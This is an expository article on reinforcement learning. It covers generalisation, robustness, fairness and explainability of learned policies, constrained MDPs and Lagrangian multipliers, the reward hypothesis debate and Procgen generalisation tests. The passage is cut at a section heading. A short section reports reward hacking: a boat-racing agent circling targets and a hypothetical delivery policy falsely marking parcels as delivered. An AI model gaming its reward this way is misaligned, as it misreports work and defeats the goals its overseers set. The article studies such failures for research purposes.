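# Reinforcement learning beyond reward maximisation: generalisation, robustness, fairness and explainability of learned policies

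## What a policy's return does not say about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method to play games, control robots and train language models, and they usually judge the resulting system by the total reward it collects. People who have to rely on the system will also want to know whether it works in conditions that its training did not include, withstands faults and attacks, and treats people fairly, and whether anyone can understand its decisions.

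### The standard model

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the full specification of such a task: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

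One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which favours policies that finish sooner. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. In a task of known length $\gamma$ can simply be 1. Since chance plays a part in most tasks, training aims at the expected return of a policy $\pi$, its average over many episodes:

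$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

A common way to raise $J$ is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights of the policy network directly. The computer runs the current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. For each recorded action it estimates an advantage $A$: how much more return followed than a learned estimate predicted for that state. It then changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, and starts again with fresh data. The danger is too large a step, because the data describe the old policy. PPO therefore takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises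 the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big),$$

which removes any gain from pushing the ratio further once it has left the band. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit. PPO remains a reference point for training language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it. Throughout the loop, only rewards separate a good action from a bad one.

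### Two delivery policies with the same return

In an invented example, a van has 60 parcels to deliver each day, 30 in a harbour district and 30 in a hill district across a bridge. The state contains the outstanding parcels, the time, the van's position and the current travel times. The action is the next address. The reward is 1 for each parcel that arrives within its promised window and 0 for each late one. The day has a fixed end, so $\gamma = 1$ and the return is the number of parcels delivered on time.

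Suppose training in a simulated city has produced two candidate policies. Policy A is a neural network that uses all the inputs. Policy B uses only the clock and the list of parcels, and consists of nine rules that fit on a card, such as serving the harbour first, street by street in a fixed order, and crossing the bridge at a fixed hour.

| Parcels on time per day, on average | Policy A (network) | Policy B (nine rules) |
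|---|---|---|
| In the simulated city used for training | 48 | 48 |
| With the bridge closed | 45 | 31 |
| With the position reading wrong by up to 100 metres, in the most damaging way | 26 | 48 |
| Harbour and hill separately, in the training city | 24 and 24 | 29 and 19 |
| Can the depot manager work out the next address by hand? | No | Yes |

Policy A accounts for travel times, so it reroutes the van when the bridge shuts. It also relies on the position reading, so a false reading sends the van down the wrong streets. Policy B ignores position, so a false reading doesn't affect it. However, its fixed order fails when the bridge shuts, and it serves the harbour before the hill every day. The first row alone gives a company no reason to prefer either policy.

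### What each property depends on

Generalisation is a policy's ability to maintain its return in situations that its training did not include. Robustness is its ability to maintain its return when something disturbs or attacks its observations, its actions or the environment's response. Fairness is how acceptably a policy distributes benefits and burdens among the people it affects. Explainability is how well a person can understand why a policy acts as it does and predict what it will do. A claim about any of these properties means little until someone specifies the relevant situations, disturbances, standard of acceptability or person.

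A claim that a policy generalises must specify the situations it generalises to. Policy A copes with a closed bridge, but it may still fail in snow or in another city. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that generalisation is a class of problems, and that improving it in some settings could harm it in others. They also criticise much research for relying on benchmarks, such as Atari video games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine, that tested each policy in the same environment it had trained in. The resulting policies did badly after slight changes to the environment, and often failed when researchers changed only the random seed that set the starting conditions.

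Robustness needs a stated set of disturbances. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, U),$$

where $U$ is whatever is uncertain and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of forms it may take. $U$ can be the observed state (a faulty sensor), the action (a weak motor), the transitions (a street that behaves differently from the simulator) or the reward. The inner minimum makes this a worst case, whereas a test of generalisation usually takes an average over new situations. The border between the two is not sharp: Kirk and colleagues class worst-case training as a sub-problem of generalisation, while Xu and colleagues treat the two side by side. The choice of set matters more than the label. Policy B looks invulnerable as long as the attacker can touch only the position reading,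 but it runs by the clock, and an attacker who could shift the clock would ruin it.

Fairness depends on how returns are distributed among people. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual reward serves one objective, such as output or points in a game, and that maximising it need not take groups or individuals into account. To assess fairness, an evaluator has to keep a list of returns, one for each person or group, and choose a formula that ranks such lists. Of the two delivery policies, A has the list (24, 24) and the other has (29, 19). Their sums are equal, but A ranks higher if the formula uses the return for the worse-off district, which is 24 under A and 19 under the other policy. The choice of groups matters as much as the formula, since a policy that serves both districts equally might still be late mostly for people on upper floors.

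Explainability depends on the form of the policy and on who is reading. The depot manager can apply nine rules by hand, but not a network's weights. Watching the network run is a weak substitute. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which concerns people who train agents through feedback, cites work by Amitai and Amir showing that a few recorded runs do not easily summarise a general policy, so people struggle to predict how it will perform elsewhere. A review of mobile networks, *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders*, counts end users and legal authorities among the readers of explanations, each with their own goals. An account of the van's route that satisfies a regulator may be useless to a resident of the hill. The account may also be false. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that explanations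 can mislead and that people can manipulate them.

### Why the average leaves all four open

A policy's return $J$, however high, does not show whether the policy generalises or is robust, fair or explainable. $J$ is an expectation over the states that the policy meets in one environment, so changing what the policy does in a state it never meets there does not change $J$. Yet a closed bridge or a false reading can bring up such states. The rewards in the sum are totals over everyone, so moving five on-time parcels from the hill to the harbour does not change $J$ either. And $J$ depends on a policy only through the actions it picks, so a network and a rule list that pick the same action everywhere have the same return, however hard the network is to read.

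In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must finish five jobs without running out of fuel. They used imitation instead of reward so that every network learned from the same data. They then computed each network's exact behaviour with a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically, which is a stronger condition than equal return, and finished all five jobs with certainty. The researchers took five of these and raised the number of jobs to seven. One network still always succeeded, one succeeded 94 percent of the time, one succeeded 18 percent of the time, and two never did. The longer task was feasible, since the optimal policy finishes even ten jobs every time. The importance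 of the inputs also differed between networks, with fuel ranking second for some and third for others. This is one small simulated task, but it is enough to show that policies with equal return can generalise differently.

Two routes can also have the same return and pass the same formal test of required behaviour for different reasons. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) considers a grid in which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever steps on a trigger, later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes have the same return, and both satisfy the rule with certainty. One steps on the trigger and then resets. The other never touches the trigger, so it satisfies the reset clause only because it never needs to reset. To separate them, Bacchiani checks whether each route would still pass if resetting were impossible. Only the route that avoids the trigger would,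 so its pass is not evidence that the agent resets when it should.

An average return can also hide failures in rare cases. If one parcel in 200 is urgent medicine, a policy that delivers all the medicine late loses at most half a percent of the possible return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), which studies agents that request medical findings before committing to a decision, analyses high-risk cases separately for this reason. It also audits the steps of each run, so a policy with a higher mean reward can still count as having learned an exploitative procedure.

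Return is still useful for assessing some of these properties. Evaluators can assess generalisation by measuring return in new situations, and robustness by measuring it under the worst disturbance in the set. For fairness, they need outcomes broken down by person or group. For explainability, they have to examine the policy itself and check whether the people who are supposed to understand it do, because return can't show this.

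### A wrong reward is a separate fault

A policy can earn a high return without doing the intended task if the reward is badly specified. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, instead of finishing the course. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players because the game gave points for hitting targets, not for progress along the course. DeepMind (2020) attributed the behaviour to an intermediate reward that had changed which policy was optimal.

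More training on that reward would only make the boat better at circling. The delivery reward, by contrast, measures something the company does want, which is parcels arriving on time, and both policies achieve it. Their weaknesses involve things the reward does not count, or conditions under which nobody measured it. Researchers dispute whether a careful enough reward could account for all of these. A policy can have such weaknesses and also be trained on a faulty reward. If the reward counted parcels that the van's computer had marked as delivered, a policy might learn to mark them at the depot gate, and it might also fail when the bridge shuts. Correcting the reward would stop the false marking but might not fix the failure at the bridge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems are harder to separate when the reward itself is uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward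 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this overlap by applying robust optimisation to rewards that only correlate with the real goal.

### Four literatures

The four properties came into reinforcement learning by different routes. Separate training and test sets were standard in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, well before researchers applied the idea to policies. Attacks on a policy's observations extend earlier work on adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier fail. Fairness was an old subject in philosophy and economics, and machine-learning researchers studied it mostly in one-shot decisions such as classification. Reuel and Ma (2024) date its study in reinforcement learning to a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues, and describe understanding of it as still nascent. In a 2024 conference keynote,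 *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning*, Nowé called transparency and explainability underexplored in the field. Further overviews of explainability have since appeared, such as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The tests for these properties also developed separately. Researchers on generalisation withhold some levels of a game from training, those on robustness build attacks, those on fairness compare outcomes across groups, and those on explainability may ask people what they understood. Xu and colleagues complained in 2022 that existing surveys each covered a limited part of the subject. Their own survey covers robustness, generalisation and safety, meaning limits on harmful outcomes, but has no heading for fairness or explainability. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluation protocols that score task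 performance, robustness, transfer to other tasks and the quality of explanations, but not fairness.

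## Four ways to write a property into the training problem

A high return guarantees none of the four properties, so an engineer who wants one has to change the problem the training algorithm solves. The four usual ways are to subtract a penalty from the reward, set a limit the policy must meet, maximise the worst case over a set of conditions instead of the average, or search only among policies of a certain form.

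Another invented example shows how a penalty differs from a limit. A warehouse robot can follow a fast policy, A, or a cautious one, B. The cost is the average number of near-collisions per shift. Policy A has a return of 10 per shift and a cost of 4, while policy B has a return of 6 and a cost of 1. The warehouse accepts a cost of at most 2.

### A weighted penalty in the reward

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, here 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode. With a fixed weight $w$, the problem becomes

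$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - w\,C(\pi).$$

The engineer replaces each reward $r_t$ with $r_t - w c_t$ and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This suits preferences that have no natural threshold, such as smooth movement or low energy use. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties for firm requirements but recommends them for soft preferences.

The typical failure is that no weight produces the cost the engineer intended. In the warehouse, A scores $10 - 4w$ and B scores $6 - w$, so they tie at $w = 4/3$. Below that weight, training picks A, which has twice the permitted cost. Above it, training picks B, which earns 4 fewer units of return and uses only half the allowance.

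Ramirez and colleagues measured a similar jump in supervised learning. They required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or below, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. The penalised run closest to the target had 74 percent accuracy, although 84 percent was attainable at the target itself. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each extra trial requires a full training run.

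A weight that works on one task may also fail on another. For each of five simulated tasks, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest tested weight up to which agents kept more than 75 percent of their unpenalised return. This weight was 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that weights make accountability harder. A team that lowers $w$ from 2 to 1 relaxes the requirement in a way that looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 2 near-collisions to 4 is much harder to overlook.

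### A constraint and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps the limit in the problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

In the warehouse, the limit $d$ is 2, in the same units as the cost. If the robot is allowed to choose its policy at random at the start of each shift, it can run A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The average cost is then $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, which reaches the limit at $p = 1/3$. The average return at $p = 1/3$ is $10/3 + 12/3 \approx 7.33$, which is better than B alone. Constraints suit requirements that somebody can state as a threshold, such as a ceiling on harm or on the gap between two groups.

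The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian combines return and cost using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to minimise $L$. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$ (or any $\lambda$, if the cost equals the limit exactly), and $L$ equals the return. So maximising $L$ against this opponent is the same as solving the constrained problem.

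Algorithms reverse the order and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi, \lambda).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is constant, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. In a finite CMDP whose constraint some policy can satisfy, the reversal does not change the optimal value as long as policies may randomise, because return and cost are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. In the warehouse, the inner maximum is $10 - 2\lambda$ when A is the better policy and $6 + \lambda$ when B is. It is lowest at $\lambda = 4/3$, where $L$ is 7.33, the return of the best mixture.

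The multiplier also measures how much the return rises per unit the limit is loosened. With $d = 3$, the robot could run A two thirds of the time, for a return of 8.67, which is 4/3 more than before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C - d)$, so a step that lowers $L$ raises $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the limit. This gives the update loop:

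1. Set $\lambda$ to 0, and choose a step size $\eta$.
2. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record its rewards and costs.
3. Improve the policy on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. With PPO, this means replacing the advantage by the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.
4. Estimate the average cost per episode, $C$.
5. Replace $\lambda$ by $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(C - d))$. The price rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack.
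6. Return to step 2.

Xu and colleagues note that any unconstrained algorithm can do the policy step. If the multiplier never stops growing, that often means no policy can meet the limit.

Here is the loop in the warehouse with $\eta = 0.5$, assuming for simplicity that each round finds the better of the two policies at the current price.

| Round | Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Policy chosen | Cost minus limit |
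|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B | −1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | +2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B | −1 |

From round 3, the loop repeats B, B, A indefinitely. Each cycle has an average cost of exactly 2 and an average return of 7.33, so the sequence of policies solves the problem. Neither A nor B solves it alone, so a company that stops training and keeps only the latest policy won't have a solution.

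Fixing the multiplier at its ideal value of 4/3 does not ensure that training finds the mixture that meets the limit, because A, B and every mixture of them then score the same. Szepesvári explains this problem in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform one is safe if the opponent can adapt. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose making the multiplier an input to the policy and continuing to update it after training. The robot would then alternate between fast and cautious work as the multiplier changed. They prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy.

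The limit in a CMDP applies to an average. When the robot runs A, it causes an average of 4 near-collisions per shift, and workers on those shifts don't benefit from the quieter ones. Some variants are stricter. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) sets a minimum probability of staying safe, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

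### Oscillation and violations during training

A real policy network changes gradually, which adds delay to the loop. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the multiplier as an integral controller, which in control engineering means that it responds to the running sum of past errors. That sum is at its peak when the cost falls to the limit, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious than necessary. The sum shrinks only while the cost is under the limit, and by the time the cost climbs back, the multiplier is too low to stop it.

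The policy also breaks the limit early in training, because the multiplier starts at zero. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller at first followed electricity demand closely and violated its temperature limits, then came within them as the multipliers grew. It still ended with fewer violations than controllers trained with fixed weights. Violations in a simulator do no harm, but a robot that trains on a real warehouse floor has real near-collisions. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) criticises Lagrangian methods for this reason and aims for a method that respects the limit throughout training.

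Most remedies change how the multiplier is updated. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), added a term for the size of the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing, so the multiplier can react before the sum of past excesses builds up. Zhang and colleagues object that the strengths of these terms need careful tuning and rarely transfer between tasks. Their own controller estimates the disturbance affecting the cost and cancels it. It also starts from a loose limit and tightens it smoothly, deliberately tolerating some early violations. On standard benchmarks it cut the rate of violations by up to 74 percent and their size by up to 89 percent, so some violations remained even in the best cases. Multipliers for individual states are even harder to control, and according to the 2026 work on multiplier networks,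 training these networks stably is an open challenge.

A fixed penalty is still not the better choice for a firm limit. In the classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier hit the 70 percent target, while no fixed weight on the same grid of values did. The multiplier added about 5 percent to computing time. The researchers also concede that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data. A robot that keeps to its limit in one warehouse may break it in another, so a constraint on harm is reliable only where the policy generalises.

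### A worst case over a set of conditions

Instead of weighting a penalty, an engineer can list the conditions the policy must handle and maximise the return in the worst of them. This is the robustness objective from the previous section, $\max_{\pi} \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, U)$. It also promotes fairness if $\mathcal{U}$ is a list of people and $J(\pi, U)$ is the return of person $U$, because training then maximises the return of whoever is worst off.

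The choice between the two delivery policies depends on which conditions are in the set. If the set contains normal days and days with the bridge closed, the network's worst return is 45 and the rule card's is 31, so the network is chosen. Adding false position readings lowers the network's worst return to 26, while the rule card's stays at 31, so the rule card is chosen. The formula does not account for how often each condition occurs, so one implausible attack can determine which policy is used on every ordinary day. A danger left out of the set has no effect on the choice.

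A cautious agent also misses out on reward when its opponent is weak. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, point out that an agent maximising reward can exploit other agents' mistakes, whereas a worst-case strategy is designed for opponents that make none. The algorithms that search for the inner minimum belong with robust training.

### A restriction on which policies may compete

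The remaining form leaves the reward alone and shrinks the set of candidates:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{small}}}\ J(\pi).$$

The class $\Pi_{\text{small}}$ might contain only decision trees with at most ten branches, so that a person can read whichever tree training selects. Explainability is the usual reason for such a restriction, but it can also enforce some safety limits. If the last layer of a robot's network caps the robot's speed, every policy in the class stays within that limit during and after training.

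The typical failure is that the class contains no good policy, or that it contains one but nobody can find it. How much performance drops depends on the task, and the drop may not show up in training. The van's nine rules matched the network in the simulated city but fell 14 parcels behind it when the bridge closed.

Szepesvári analyses a simple restriction that allows only deterministic policies, which never randomise. Companies have reason to want this because a customer or a court may not accept a random choice as the explanation of a decision. In a CMDP, the best deterministic policy can be worse than the best randomised one by as much as the full gap between the best and worst policies. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

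In the warehouse, banning the random choice between A and B leaves only B and lowers the return by 1.33. Suppose the engineers then find a policy C with return 7 and cost 2. C is the best permitted policy, but no fixed penalty selects it, because C beats A only when the penalty per unit of cost is above 1.5 and beats B only when it is below 1. The plain multiplier loop also misses C and keeps jumping between A and B. Penalising the square of the excess over the limit can fix this. With a weight of 1 on this penalty, A scores 10 − 4 = 6, B scores 6 and C scores 7. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a similar quadratic term to the multiplier, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend them when the plain loop fails to settle.

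### Whether one reward could express everything

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that is right, a good enough reward would make constraints and the other forms unnecessary in principle, though they might still be convenient.

Silver and colleagues separately claim that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. An animal that eats fruit meets new trees, droughts and injuries, so it must generalise from past situations to collect much reward. An agent that faces others with unknown strategies has to hedge, which gives it a degree of robustness. Their argument therefore covers generalisation and robustness to the extent that collecting reward requires them. In a simulated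 city whose bridge never closes, an agent can maximise reward without learning to handle a closure. Silver and colleagues do not discuss fairness or readable decisions, which an environment encourages only if the reward depends on them, for example through human feedback.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, one per objective. Their mathematical argument concerns weighted sums. Some of the best trade-offs lie in dents of the Pareto front, as C does, and no set of weights favours them. They also argue from three of the four properties:

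- On generalisation, they grant that a single reward can teach an agent to handle new states, but not new goals. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch almost at once when priorities change.
- On fairness, they point out that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives, and that people disagree about how to weigh them.
- On explainability, an agent with separate objectives can report which trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to. An agent with one reward can report little more than that its action scored highest.

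A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, objected that a formula combining the vector into one score is just a more complicated single objective. The commenter granted two advantages, which are that people can inspect the vector and can change the formula while the system runs. The objection holds if the formula applies to each step's rewards, but not if it applies to expected totals. For example, "the highest return with an average cost of at most 2" gives a single ranking of policies, but in the warehouse no weighted sum of return and cost singles out the top-ranked policy.

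Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current state and action, not on history. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. Some demands for equal treatment have the same structure. Suppose the van may either leave parcels with neighbours or take them back to the depot, as long as it does the same in both districts. A reward that makes both consistent policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each district, so the inconsistent policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any such reward. Their results also bear on generalisation, because a task can have a suitable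 reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires. It shows that a standard reward can represent preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice: the preferences must compare every pair of options (completeness), contain no cycles (transitivity), stay the same when both options are mixed in the same proportion with a third (independence), and, for any three ranked options, treat some mixture of the best and worst as equal to the middle one (continuity). The fifth specifies how a preference may change when the same step is added before both histories, and it determines the discount factor. Abel's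 equal-treatment type of task violates the fifth axiom, but adding information to the state, such as what the van did in the harbour, can remove the violation.

Constraints violate independence and continuity. In the warehouse, B is preferable to A because A breaks the limit. But if the robot follows either policy for half its shifts and stands idle for the rest, with no return and no cost, A's mixture has return 5 and cost 2, while B's has return 3 and cost 0.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so A's is now preferable. Someone who finds independence compelling will conclude that a hard limit on an average is odd to want. A warehouse operator whose insurer sets the limit may accept the reversal. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a compatible result for a wider class of goals that includes CMDPs, showing that no reward that stays the same over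 time can express them all. The multiplier loop avoids this limitation by changing the reward as it runs.

The closest that Bowling and colleagues come to robustness is risk aversion. An agent that must keep its total reward steady may need to choose a low reward after a lucky start and a high one after an unlucky start, which again requires the state to record what happened earlier. Explainability falls outside their framework because they treat policies that produce the same histories as equally good. A reward on histories therefore cannot express a preference for a readable rule list over a network that always acts the same way, though restricting the class of policies can.

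Later replies have mostly accepted this analysis but disagreed about its importance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can encode only goals that are always comparable and share a common measure, which is a real restriction if, for example, justice and mercy share no such measure. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that having many drives is no obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can carry any dependence on context. The obstacle it sees is that some drives set minimum levels to meet instead of quantities to maximise. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes furthest on explainability, arguing that reward maximisation destroys interpretability and that planning should use explicit goals and constraints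 with no reward function. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) keeps reward in the standard approach and cites 2025 work that extends it to goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

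## Generalisation: testing and training for situations not seen before

Closing the bridge tested the two delivery policies on only one change to one city. To measure generalisation more fully, an evaluator has to describe the whole family of environments the policy may encounter, train it on some and test it on others.

### A family of environments

A contextual Markov decision process is an MDP with an extra variable, the context $c$, which stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes. The context can affect the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes. In a video game, the context may be the random seed used to generate a level. In a medical example from Kirk and colleagues, each patient is a context, because patients react differently to the same treatment. The policy may observe all of the context, part of it or none.

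The evaluator picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}\big[J(\pi, c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}\big[J(\pi, c)\big].$$

The policy gets no further training in the test contexts, although one with a memory may still adapt within an episode.

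How hard the test is depends on how the two sets relate. Suppose the van's context consists of the number of parcels and the traffic delay. Kirk and colleagues' survey distinguishes several cases:

- New draws from the same distribution: the van trains on 200 random days from last year, and the evaluator tests it on other random days from that year.
- Interpolation: training covers 40 to 80 parcels and delays of 0 to 20 minutes in all sorts of combinations, and the test uses a new pair inside both ranges.
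- Combinatorial interpolation: long delays occur in training only on days with few parcels, and the test combines a long delay with many parcels.
- Extrapolation: the test uses 120 parcels, a 45-minute delay, or both. Going outside the range on more factors makes the test harder.

If an environment's only setting is a random seed, evaluators can generate new random situations but cannot control a specific factor, such as the length of a delay. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine random generation with factors the researcher can set.

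They also recommend using return in the test contexts as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. A policy that acts at random has a gap near zero, and an easy test set can hide a weakness. The gap matters most to someone who needs assurance that performance after deployment will stay close to performance in training, and who may prefer a policy with a slightly lower test return and a much smaller gap.

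### Measuring the gap

The usual procedure, when a generator can supply many levels, is as follows:

1. Set aside a group of test levels, and don't use them for training or for tuning.
2. Train separate policies on sets of different sizes, for example 100, 500 and 2,000 levels, with the same number of training steps for each. Repeat with several random seeds.
3. Freeze each final policy and measure its average return on its own training levels and on the test levels.
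4. Plot both averages against the number of training levels.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. These are the results for the larger of two networks, averaged over five runs:

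| Training levels | Training levels solved (%) | Unseen levels solved (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The agent trained on 100 levels has the highest training score of the five but fails a third of new levels. The number of levels needed to generalise also varies between tasks. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 percent of those and 68 percent of new ones, and the gap did not close fully until agents trained on 128,000 mazes.

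Procgen extended the approach to 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. For routine comparisons, they recommended 500 training levels in the hard setting and 200 in the easy one. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in Atari games, where a player always starts at the same point. In most games the agents became competent at the early levels, but when the order was randomised, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

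### Comparing the result with random play

Procgen is still in use. *Impoola* (2025), a paper on average pooling in the image-processing network, plots separate curves for training and unseen levels in both difficulty settings. But the gap between training and unseen levels can be hard to interpret without a reference point. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes measuring how a policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores on the same levels.

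Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of the Procgen game Heist for 25 million steps. They averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same two sets, so the agents had learned to solve the training levels but did no better than chance on new ones. After only 8 million steps the gap was smaller, at 1.54, but the agents did no better than chance on unseen levels then either. Measuring random play takes minutes, but Keshari notes that a policy can beat random play without being competent.

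### Changing one factor at a time

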